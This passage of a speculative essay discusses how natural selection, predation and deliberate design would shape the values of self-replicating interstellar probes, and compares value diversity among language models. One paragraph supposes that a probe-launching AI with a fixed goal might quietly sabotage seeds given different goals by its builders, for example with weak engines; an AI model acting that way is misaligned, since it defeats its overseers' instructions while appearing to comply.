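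Selection can favor a goal only if daughter probes inherit it from their parents. Wiley discusses a 1998 model by Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of wanting to expand, whatever its parent wanted. Only expansionist colonies found new ones, but two-thirds of those new colonies stay put, so expansionism never becomes more common. If daughters copied their parents' attitude, every colony after the first generation would be expansionist. Faithful copying protects a goal from random errors, but it also lets selection act on any differences that do arise.

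### Hanson's race for empty stars

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models where such selection might lead. In the model, space is almost empty except for "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, and that each colony chooses its own strategy. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps the oasis. In his model, expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the front behave.

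The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, if it finds only empty oases, is

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources it has when it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. For example, a colony that can afford 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, will found ten new colonies.

But this colony could give up some of its ten successors to spread faster. It could launch sooner, when it can build fewer seeds, or send them on longer and more dangerous flights. As long as at least one seed survives on average, its lineage continues and pulls ahead of slower ones. Colonies can keep making this trade until *G* falls to 1, so at the very front each colony founds just one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches.

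Most of the seeds die on the way, so colonies at the front would put a lot of resources into making them tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to the square root of the original number. A colony that had to launch a trillion plain seeds could instead launch a million tougher ones, and would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each.

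Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Most settled space would eventually lie far behind the front, but its inhabitants would descend from frontier colonists. If they kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

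The model predicts nothing for a fleet of exact copies whose goals never change, because selection has no differences to act on. If the copies' goals can mutate, racers eventually take over the front, and one set of shared values replaces another. A fleet that starts with ten different goals reaches the same result sooner because it doesn't have to wait for mutations.

Some variety could survive behind the front. In Hanson's model, the racers never occupy every oasis, and they ignore resources that can't support fast growth. Slower colonists with other preferences could use what was left. However, a second wave from the same origin, travelling at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

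Hanson acknowledges that he did not model these slower waves carefully and that he left out ways colonies might coordinate. He later argued (Hanson 2008) that which "personalities" prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

### Shulman's patient probes

Hanson showed that selection favours fast expansion, but an AI can expand fast for many reasons. Carl Shulman made this reply in 2012, and both Assadi and *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* discuss it. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives.

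The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy. They send probes at nearly full speed until they have claimed the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then use their resources for happy lives. Their probes only need to carry the extra instruction to make this switch.

That burden is tiny. Any such probe needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). An instruction about what to do after the race might add a billionth to that data, and could be as simple as an order to obey later messages from home. Since the engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than the memory, Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow a probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light years.

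At close to the speed of light, a gap of 0.01 light years is a delay of less than four days. Differences in the distances between stars, or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more. If random delays gave each side's arrival time at a distant galaxy a standard deviation of one year, the Eudaimonians' chance of arriving first would be 49.7% instead of 50%.

The Eudaimonians would also waste resources if doing so left them in control of more in the end. They might dismantle whole solar systems to make a few probes slightly faster. But they would stop when there was little left to claim, and would have no reason to use up the last systems they settled.

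Shulman's reply depends on the reachable universe being finite. If the two civilisations started ten light years apart and unclaimed resources went on forever, even a penalty of one trillionth would be decisive. The Eudaimonians would be ten light years behind after ten trillion light years, and the Locusts would eventually surround them. But the expansion of the universe puts everything more than about 16.6 billion light years away out of reach. The penalty would have to be about 600 times Shulman's figure to put the Eudaimonians ten light years behind over that distance.

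The number of generations matters too. Suppose equal numbers of fast and slow probes set out, and the slow ones leave slightly fewer surviving offspring in each generation. The table shows how many slow probes remain for every 100 fast ones.

| Shortfall in offspring per generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.004 | practically none |
| 0.01% | 99.9 | 90 | 37 |
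| One in a million | 99.999 | 99.9 | 99 |

*Space races* similarly contrasts Hanson's model, where short hops allow selection over many generations, with long-range settlement, which takes only a few. A fleet that flew directly to distant galaxies could therefore have a goal that moderately hindered its expansion without falling far behind.

### Which goals could survive the race

Shulman's figure of one trillionth counts only the weight of an instruction that a probe does not act on until the race is over. A goal that restricts how the probe expands would put it at a much greater disadvantage. If a probe had to spend a year at each star checking for life before it started to mine, it would lose 10,000 years over 10,000 hops. Rivals travelling at 0.1*c* could cover 1,000 light years in that time, so they would claim most of the far side of the Galaxy first.

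Selection would therefore work mainly against goals that limit how probes can expand. A goal of filling the universe with music could do as well as one of filling it with happiness, but a rule against harming alien life could be a serious handicap. Similarly, a commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that if the most advanced technology required computer programs that suffer, civilisations that refused to create them would lose to those that did not care, or that accepted the suffering in order to compete.

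A patient probe must also keep its final goal throughout a race in which it never acts on it. A mutant that lost the goal would gain almost no speed, so it would be unlikely to outcompete the others. But it would do no worse either, so competition would not eliminate it. Assadi warns that goals with no use in competition might eventually disappear, as whales' feet did.

Something similar happened in Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Tom Ray filled with programs that copied themselves imperfectly and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Then parasites evolved that could not reproduce without other programs. Ray's programs gained speed by becoming shorter, but a probe carrying exabytes of data would gain almost no speed by losing one instruction.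 Its final goal would therefore depend on error correction and safeguards against goal drift, which can be strong.

Patience may be harder to guarantee than memory. Assadi notes that groups would have to give up present consumption for benefits in the very distant future, and doubts that they would reliably do so. An AI could wait more easily than a human society if its builders gave it a goal that did not favour the near future. Colonies far behind the front could also stop racing early, once no probe they launched could reach a star before others claimed it.

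If Shulman is right, the fleet would keep most of whatever variety of goals it started with, so a fleet with a single goal would keep that goal. If ten goals started with a hundred seeds each, every goal would end up with roughly a tenth of the colonies, as long as all ten were compatible with racing. The colonies would all behave much like Locusts during the race, and their differences would show only after it ended.

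### Selection before launch

Some goals may have an advantage before any probe leaves the solar system. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that people or AIs who want to expand will tend to gain more resources than those who do not, and so will have more influence over what happens in space. This selection could happen within a civilisation and between civilisations. If a civilisation locked in its values early, selection within it would stop, but more expansionist civilisations would still end up with more territory.

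The essay's author gives an example in a reply to a commenter. Suppose some people want to expand regardless of the risk and others want to expand only if it is safe. If each group has its own programme, the reckless one is likely to launch first. If cautious people join the reckless programme to make it safer, they may slow it down and lose their positions, leaving only people who do not press hard for safety.

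The thesis is almost true by definition, since values that favour expansion lead to more expansion. The important question is how strong this effect is, and the author is very unsure. The commenter thinks it is fairly weak within our civilisation, because the people now seeking control of advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically so. Shulman argues that people with many different goals would have a reason to settle space before others do, which would also weaken the effect.

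Even a weak effect would matter to a hedge if it influenced every seed. A uniform fleet would carry the goal of whoever won the race to launch, but even a varied fleet might carry ten goals that all came from people willing to take large risks to be early. If those people shared a moral blind spot, the seeds would be less independent than they appeared.

### Probes that prey on other probes

A mutant could also spread by consuming other probes. In 2005 Chyba and Hand suggested that some probes might mutate into predators and keep the total number of probes low, which could explain why nobody has seen alien probes. A finished probe would be attractive prey because taking it apart would probably use less energy than mining and refining raw materials.

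Wiley objected that the predators would rarely catch anything. Probes at the front move outward as fast as they can, and Nicholson and Forgan agree that predators with the same top speed would struggle to catch them. A predator that appeared on the eastern side of the expansion could block access to the stars beyond it, but it could not stop the probes heading west before they reached the Galaxy's edge.

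Nicholson and Forgan also report Wiley's qualification that probes that stay behind in explored systems remain exposed to predators. This is a serious exception for settlement because a colony has to stay at its star, so predators could consume the colonies even if speed protected the explorers.

Two studies have modelled such predators with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated a network of 500 stars with both kinds of probe moving between them. His predators could reproduce only by eating prey, so they died off when prey became scarce. In one typical run, each star could support 20,000 prey. If we ignore the small flow between stars, his equations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The prey, which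 are the original probes, become much rarer but survive throughout the network.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. They argued that a mutant probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids, so it would not starve without prey. If *x* is the number of original probes and *y* the number of predators, their equations are

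d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

The original probes multiply at a rate α, lose members to predators at a rate set by β, and turn into predators at a rate *B*. The predators gain from eating prey at a rate set by δ and die at a rate γ. The new term, *Ay*, is the predators' growth from mining.

In the main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, *B* is 0.01 and *A* is 0.95, in arbitrary units. The original probes decline whenever *y* is above (α − *B*)/β, or 1.98. Mining alone makes the predators grow at a rate of *A* − γ, or 0.75, so they always pass this level and stay above it. If there are 300 of each kind at the start, the original probes quickly die out and the predators go on multiplying. The same happens if *B* is zero and the mutation occurs only once.

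If the predators can't mine at all, *A* is 0 and both kinds can survive. In one such example, with predators that also break down easily, the populations settle at five original probes for every predator. With other parameter values, the populations rise and fall in cycles.

These results depend on the models' assumptions. Chen and colleagues left out travel between stars, so their prey cannot flee. Forgan included travel, but his predators can't live without prey. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that unlimited growth is impossible because each probe takes up space. But a limit on numbers would save the original probes in the 2022 model only if it kept the predators below 1.98.

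The original probes' values could survive the probes' extinction. Chen and colleagues define a predator as a probe that no longer recognises the original kind as "self" and treats it as a resource. The mutation that produced a predator might leave its terminal goal of mapping planets unchanged, in which case the monoculture would survive even if predators destroyed nearly everything the builders had launched. If the mutation also changed the goal, the predators would form a new monoculture, which might last only until one of them produced a still more successful predator.

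Even without mutation, probes launched with different goals might use one another as raw material from the start. The variety of goals would then last only where colonies were out of reach or could defend themselves.

### When the first distribution lasts

If holding a star system is much easier than conquering it, a condition called defence dominance, selection by conquest could stop once colonies are established. A colony could then spend its resources on art or happy lives without losing its star to a neighbour that spent everything on weapons. Assadi compares such colonies to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, who kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

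The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that under these conditions the first distribution of star systems could last indefinitely. On Earth, new weapons eventually overcame defences such as castles and trenches. But a civilisation that had discovered nearly every possible technology would have few such weapons left to invent. Owners might still trade star systems or give them away, but the outcome would depend heavily on who owned them first.

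Physical constraints probably favor defenders. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invading ship must carry enough fuel to slow down on arrival. The fuel needed rises steeply with speed. If a ship's engine expels exhaust at 0.03*c*, stopping from 0.1*c* takes about 27 tonnes of fuel for every tonne delivered, and stopping from 0.2*c* takes about 785 tonnes. The first settlers need just as much fuel, but they arrive in an empty system, whereas an invader meets a defender with the industry of a whole star system.

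Robert Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in wars between galaxies. Civilisations would therefore probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first. The case is weaker for neighbouring stars, where an attacker has a shorter distance to travel and can send reinforcements sooner.

An attacker that wanted only to destroy a colony would not have to brake, so it could launch projectiles that struck at close to the speed of light. Such an attack would not spread the attacker's values unless the attacker also settled the ruins, but it could destroy the only colony with good values. Defence dominance also does not protect a colony against a mutant that arises inside it and takes over, or against values that change through learning.

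Defence dominance would not prevent the race for unclaimed stars either. Arriving first is worth even more if the first arrival can hold a system forever. In its proposal for a guardian on every probe, Forethought acknowledges that racers might burn the cosmic commons even if space favours defence, but considers it unclear how much they would waste. Defence dominance would then preserve whatever mix of values the race had produced.

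The race to claim stars could be short. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. If stars go to whoever gets there first, a group that launches a year late from the same place at the same speed will find almost everything taken. Auctioning the stars would instead favour whoever was richest at the time.

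If a uniform fleet claimed every star under these conditions, its monoculture would be close to permanent, since no outsider could dislodge it and no empty stars would remain. Defence dominance would also meet one requirement of a varied fleet's hedge, because probes in the minority could keep their stars without relying on the majority's goodwill. In the earlier example of 990 copies and ten independent seeds, each of the ten could hold its own star.

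## Building different values into the probes

Builders who want a hedge could deliberately give the probes different goals or designs before launch, rather than wait for learning, isolation or mutation to make the colonies differ. This is known as built-in variation. The main obstacle is that an AI in charge of the launch may have a reason to leave the variation out.

### Why an AI with one goal would not vary it

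An AI that protects its goals has a motive to copy them exactly into every seed. Suppose the builders order the planet-mapping AI to launch 100 seeds and give ten of them the goal of composing music. The AI would follow the order faithfully only if its own goal included obeying its builders. Otherwise it might build those ten seeds but give them weak engines.

Variation in values therefore has to enter in one of three ways. The builders can choose different values for the probes before they hand the launch to an AI with a fixed goal. They can make variety part of that goal, so that the AI serves it by launching probes with different values. Or several parties with different goals can bargain over who launches what.

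The table compares five designs that use these routes. "Constructed" means that the design is an example made up for comparison.

| Design | What varies | What stays common | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different terminal goals | Each seed's terminal goal | The machinery and the builders' list of goals | Constructed |
| Support for many ways of life | The societies that grow from the seeds | The goal of supporting them | Constructed, but close to a published proposal for AI |
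| Moral parliament | Possibly the decisions each colony makes | The moral theories, their weights and the voting rules | Published for people and AI, constructed for seeds |
| Reflection and revision | The goals each colony reaches | The starting goals and the rules for revising them | Published as an aim for AI, constructed for seeds |
| Independent makers | Potentially everything | Whatever the makers have in common | Published as a scenario, not as a plan |

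### Seeds with different terminal goals

The most direct design gives different seeds different terminal goals. Its builders must decide how many seeds each goal should get.

Suppose the builders have 100 seeds and assign credences (degrees of belief) of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four moral theories. Only seeds that follow the correct theory have value, and a given number of them is worth the same whichever theory is correct. Let *p*ᵢ be the credence in a theory, *x*ᵢ the number of seeds that follow it, and *v*(*x*ᵢ) the value of those seeds if the theory is correct. The builders want to maximise the sum of *p*ᵢ*v*(*x*ᵢ) over the four theories.

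| How value grows with good seeds | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As the square root | 54 | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| As the logarithm | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If value is linear, the most probable theory gets all 100 seeds, as in the earlier example of a favourite theory. The expected number of good seeds is then 40, compared with 30 if the seeds are split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among the theories.

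If value is logarithmic, one more seed for a theory adds about *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The division is best when this figure is the same for all four theories, which happens when the seeds are in proportion to the credences. The logarithm is an extreme choice. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, builders who used it would give every theory some seeds, however improbable they thought the theory was.

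Unequal stakes can change the result. If the theory with credence 0.1 makes each good seed five times as valuable as the other theories do, it contributes 0.5 per seed, more than the 0.4 from the most probable theory. If value is linear in the number of seeds, it would then get all 100. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use the term fanaticism for the extreme case, in which a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

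They also object that simply following one's favourite theory makes the result depend on how one counts theories. If the theory with credence 0.4 splits into four variants with 0.1 each, the favourite becomes the theory with 0.3. The calculation above avoids this problem as long as the four variants approve of the same seeds, because their credences then add up to 0.4.

Many people find a proportional split attractive even without a formula. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations this way in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly like this.

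Bargaining can produce the same split among parties who each want every seed. Suppose four groups each hold one of the theories, all think value is linear, and no seed can launch until they agree. A standard solution from bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, chooses the division that maximises the product

*x*₁^0.4 × *x*₂^0.3 × *x*₃^0.2 × *x*₄^0.1,

where the exponents represent each group's bargaining power. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of *p*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ, so the groups end up with 40, 30, 20 and 10 seeds. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply bargaining theory to a single undecided agent, as if parts of the agent held different theories and had to reach a deal. But a group that could launch all 100 seeds by itself would have little reason to bargain.

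Once the seeds have left, accurate copying preserves their different goals as well as it would preserve a single shared one, because each lineage copies its own goal. The probes would have to limit comparisons of goal files to their own lineage, because a repair system that compared files across the whole fleet would treat the rarer goals as damage and overwrite them.

The design fails if the goals share a mistake, such as neglecting digital minds. It can also fail if the goals differ less than their labels suggest, which could happen if the builders merely gave copies of one AI model different instructions. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked four language models to choose the action that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who held that value, their accuracy fell by up to 6.6%. Zhang,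 Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found that instructions could shift some of a model's values, while others changed only with further training.

### One goal of supporting many ways of life

Every seed could instead carry the same goal of helping many ways of life to flourish. An AI with this goal would have a reason to found different kinds of society, and accurate copying would pass that reason on to every daughter probe.

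*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI in general. It recommends a constitution that would preserve the people and institutions moral philosophy needs to keep developing, and would guarantee a minimum level of welfare to every existing being whose interests count morally.

The builders would have to define what counts as a way of life, and every colony would inherit their definition. If it covered only biological societies, no colony would support a society of digital minds. If the builders rewarded only the number of societies, an AI might found a thousand with trivial differences, such as their calendars. The builders would also have to decide which ways of life to refuse, such as one that depends on slavery, and every colony would repeat any mistake they made in setting that limit.

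Whether this design provides a hedge depends on what happens when one of the societies wants to launch its own seeds. Suppose a society of monks wants its seeds to spread only monasteries. If the AI insists that the seeds carry the goal of supporting many ways of life, the value monoculture continues, even if some of the new societies are monasteries. If the AI lets the monks choose the goal, their seeds won't inherit any mistake in the original one, but they may support no way of life except the monks' own.

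### A moral parliament in every seed

Identical seeds could also weigh several moral theories. Newberry and Ord propose that someone unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote.

Newberry and Ord give the example of a diner called Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, so they prefer the linguine. Twenty forbid pork, and ten care about all animals and accept only the curry. The linguine is permissible for 50 delegates and the curry for 30, but no delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

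The voting rule encourages such compromises because each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. To avoid unlucky draws, Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have proposed building such a parliament into an AI system, partly to restrain an AI that might seek power.

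The twist matters a great deal for a fleet of seeds. Colonies with the same parliament will tend to answer the same question in the same way if the option with the most votes always wins, but a real lottery would make them differ. If 100 colonies each used such a lottery to choose among the four theories, and the delegates found no compromise, on average 40, 30, 20 and 10 colonies would follow the four theories, as in the logarithmic allocation. The chance that no colony would follow the least probable theory is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000.

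The colonies would need to draw their random numbers from a physical process, such as radioactive decay. If every seed carried the same random-number program with the same starting number, all 100 colonies would draw the same theory.

A real lottery might be necessary anyway. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates never discover the trick, but they accept that delegates in a real parliament would notice it over time. Intelligent delegates inside a working AI might notice it too.

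Voting can also go round in circles. Suppose three theories have equal weight and rank three possible societies as follows.

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A colony that compared A with B and then the winner with C would choose C. A colony that started with B and C would choose A. Two identical seeds could therefore found different societies if they voted on the same questions in a different order. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a serious defect. Combining all decisions into one enormous vote would remove it, but they doubt that anyone could work out the result.

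Error correction would protect the parliament's files, but it would not stop the delegates from changing the next parliament's membership. Suppose a simple majority can decide which theories a daughter probe carries. The 70 delegates of the two most probable theories could agree to leave out the other two. Those two theories would then have about 57% and 43% of the seats in the daughter's parliament, and the larger could exclude the smaller from the next probe, leaving one of the original four theories after two generations.

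The builders could prevent this by not letting the delegates change the membership, but then a colony could not give a theory more weight after finding a good argument for it. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* offers a possible compromise: change the weights only as much as new moral evidence requires. For example, if an argument ruled out the theory with 40% of the seats, the other three would keep their relative shares and hold 50%, 33% and 17% of the seats.

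Even a well-protected parliament contains only the theories its builders thought of. If all of those theories share a mistake, bargaining among them will not reveal it.

### Seeds that reflect and revise their goals

A seed could carry an instruction to find out what is good and then pursue it, rather than a list of moral theories. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that this gives builders more room for error, because a somewhat wrong method of moral reasoning is more likely to correct itself than a somewhat wrong moral view is.

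He doubts that companies will build AI systems like this, because they will want models with predictable, uncontroversial moral judgments and will fear losing control of the AI. A fleet descended from commercial AI systems might therefore start with fixed views, even if its builders admitted that those views could be wrong.

Identical reflective seeds would develop different values only as their experiences and reasoning diverged. The builders could add variety by giving them different rules of reflection. For example, the rules could differ on whether a simple theory should override a strong intuition. When a colony launched its own seeds, it could pass on its moral conclusions or only its rules. Passing on the conclusions would save work but also spread any mistakes, while passing on only the rules would let each new colony work out its own conclusions.

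Builders might be unable to tell in advance where the reflection would end. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) considers an intelligent system that can rewrite all its rules, including the rule that it must never destroy itself. To be sure it will keep this rule, the system must foresee every rule change it might make and every later change those might cause. Eubanks connects this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. By the same reasoning, no general method can determine, for every self-modifying AI, whether it will ever drop a rule that tells it to keep reflecting.

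This result rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers may still be able to prove properties of a particular one. The builders would have to design the seed to make such a proof possible, which would probably mean limiting what the seed could rewrite.

### Eubanks's dilemma

Eubanks also asks how adaptable a self-replicating probe should be. A probe that builds copies from whatever it finds could in principle alter its own construction completely. Errors might then start local evolution, perhaps before the probes could reach another star, and their descendants might return to compete with the civilisation that launched them. But if engineers prevent mutation, the probes may be unable to cope with unforeseen conditions. Eubanks suggests that there may be no "sweet spot" between too much adaptability and too little, in which case a cautious civilisation might decide never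 to launch.

The dilemma comes from comparing two ways to survive: making many varied copies, or being one intelligent system that predicts danger. He illustrates it with a game in which a player gains a year of life by acting on a safe turn and dies by acting on a deadly one. Suppose odd-numbered turns are safe, except for odd multiples of 999. Identical players that act on every odd turn will all die on turn 999. In a varied fleet, a few players will happen to skip that turn and survive without understanding why. A single intelligent player has to work out the exception beforehand to survive.

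The dilemma is less severe if a probe can adapt in some ways and stay fixed in others. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes two of Hein and Baxter's probe types. An Explorer has a specific mission and detailed goals, but it can change its software and build new parts when it meets something unexpected. A Philosopher works out its strategy on arrival and designs whatever it needs. An Explorer could handle strange asteroids without changing its goals, which would address much of Eubanks's worry about survival.

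The pluralist hedge, however, still faces the dilemma over the probes' goals. A fleet of Explorers with one mission has only one set of values, but a fleet free to rewrite its goals might abandon good ones. Variety also does less to correct moral mistakes than it does to correct bad rules in Eubanks's game, because players with a bad rule die and the others survive, whereas a colony with bad values may thrive.

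Builders could vary how adaptable the seeds are, for example by fixing the goals of half and letting the other half revise theirs. The fixed half would keep the original goals if they were right, and the other half would have a chance to improve on them if they were wrong.

### Seeds from independent makers

If several groups each launch their own seeds, no AI has to act against its goal. The mapping AI launches only mapping probes, a rival launches only musical ones, and each lineage will preserve its own goal when it copies itself.

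*AGI and Lock-in* mentions, as an example of lock-in, that coordination might become permanently impossible if many independent groups sent colonisation waves in different directions. Nobody could then replace the mixture with a single plan. The paper also warns that a dominant institution could stop other groups from leaving to settle space. The groups would therefore have to launch before any one of them became dominant, or agree to protect one another's right to launch.

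Launching separately doesn't make the groups' values independent. They might train their AI systems on the same data, copy one another's methods or hire the same engineers. Comparing today's language models is a rough test of how much AI systems from separate makers differ.

### How similar different makers' models are

Models from different makers weigh values very similarly in everyday dilemmas. Huang and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and turned them into multiple-choice questions in which each answer reflected a different value, such as security or benevolence. They tested five American and five Chinese models and measured how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while among 47 people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

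This contrast probably exaggerates the difference. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000 in five wordings, so chance affected the human results far more. The average of the human answers also correlated at 0.99 with the models' answers, so much of the agreement may reflect which actions would seem sensible to most people.

Zhang and colleagues compared 106 AI models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. On a two-dimensional map of ten basic values, the models clustered at the edge of the human range. Most were farther from the nearest country's population than any two countries were from each other. The larger closed models formed the tightest clusters, and smaller open models scattered more. Flattening ten dimensions into two can make clusters look tighter than they are, but the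 distances from human populations do not depend on the map.

Models' explanations of moral judgments also contain a narrow range of values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in models' explanations, compared with 35.2% for people.

Models differ more when their principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presented twelve leading models with over 300,000 situations in which they had to put one value ahead of another, and found consistent differences between models from different makers. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, since two models can have the same priorities on average and still disagree about hard cases. A hedge depends mainly on the hard cases, so using models from different makers may provide more moral variety than the near-perfect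 correlations suggest.

Researchers dispute how similar models are when they write freely. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models was between 71% and 82%. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request will score as similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the mark Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. But without a comparison group of human writers, nobody can say whether the models are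 unusually uniform.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found rare ideas among the common ones. In their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Builders might likewise find unusual values by asking for them, although a model that can describe an unusual value may not hold it.

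The models' errors are also similar, as they were in the earlier tests of judging text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of colonies, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

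Better models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate models. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a direct link between the models. Builders who chose seeds from different companies could therefore pick near-copies without knowing it.

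A group of similar models can still include one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Similar variety among probes could be a useful hedge if only one colony needs to turn out well, as long as the colonies do not settle their differences by majority vote.

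None of these tests measured terminal goals. The models also all work as assistants for human users, which may make them more alike than probes with different missions would be. But some causes of this similarity could also affect seeds. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research that found that models' values are close to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, partly because of uneven training data. It also explains that safety work aims for uniform behaviour and treats any departure from safe behaviour as a failure. Builders who used the same safety methods on every seed might remove the differences that their hedge required.

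### Reaching beyond the builders' assumptions

Builders could get more variety by basing the seeds' values on people instead of AI models. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents by their values into five groups, ranging from 10.5% to 37.1% of the respondents. Seeds modelled on all five groups would probably differ more than seeds modelled on five leading AI systems. But the respondents all live in the same era and may share moral mistakes that only later generations will recognise.

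Choosing goals at random would avoid the builders' assumptions more completely, but nearly all of those goals, such as counting grains of sand, would probably be worthless. Groups with very different traditions could each make a seed without the others' approval. This would include ideas that a single team would have rejected, but only ideas that somebody already had.

Of the five designs, only seeds that revise their goals could deliberately search for values nobody has yet thought of. Suppose the builders in the allocation example come to think there is a 10% chance that all four theories are wrong. If value is logarithmic, they should reserve ten of the 100 seeds for this possibility and give the four theories 36, 27, 18 and 9. They can't write a fixed goal for the ten reserved seeds, because they don't know what it should be, but they can give those seeds rules for looking for one.

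## The dangers of divergence and the proposal for a common guardian

Colonies with different values can protect the future only if they do not destroy one another. A colony could attack its neighbours, or cause an accident that spreads across the Galaxy. Some writers therefore see this variety, which the pluralist hedge relies on, as a danger in itself.

### Whether different colonies would fight

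Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, argued in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that settling space could make human extinction more likely. The political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired the argument. Like the hedge, the argument starts from the prediction that settlers will diverge. Natural selection would slowly change the people on each planet, and technology that alters bodies and brains would change them faster. Their languages, religions and governments would change too. Eventually one colony might be unable to understand another's motives. It might even doubt that the other's inhabitants were conscious, and so see no moral reason to spare them.

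Mistrust could then lead to war even if every colony wanted peace. If one colony builds lasers to defend itself, its neighbour may suspect an attack and build lasers of its own, which seems to confirm the first colony's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

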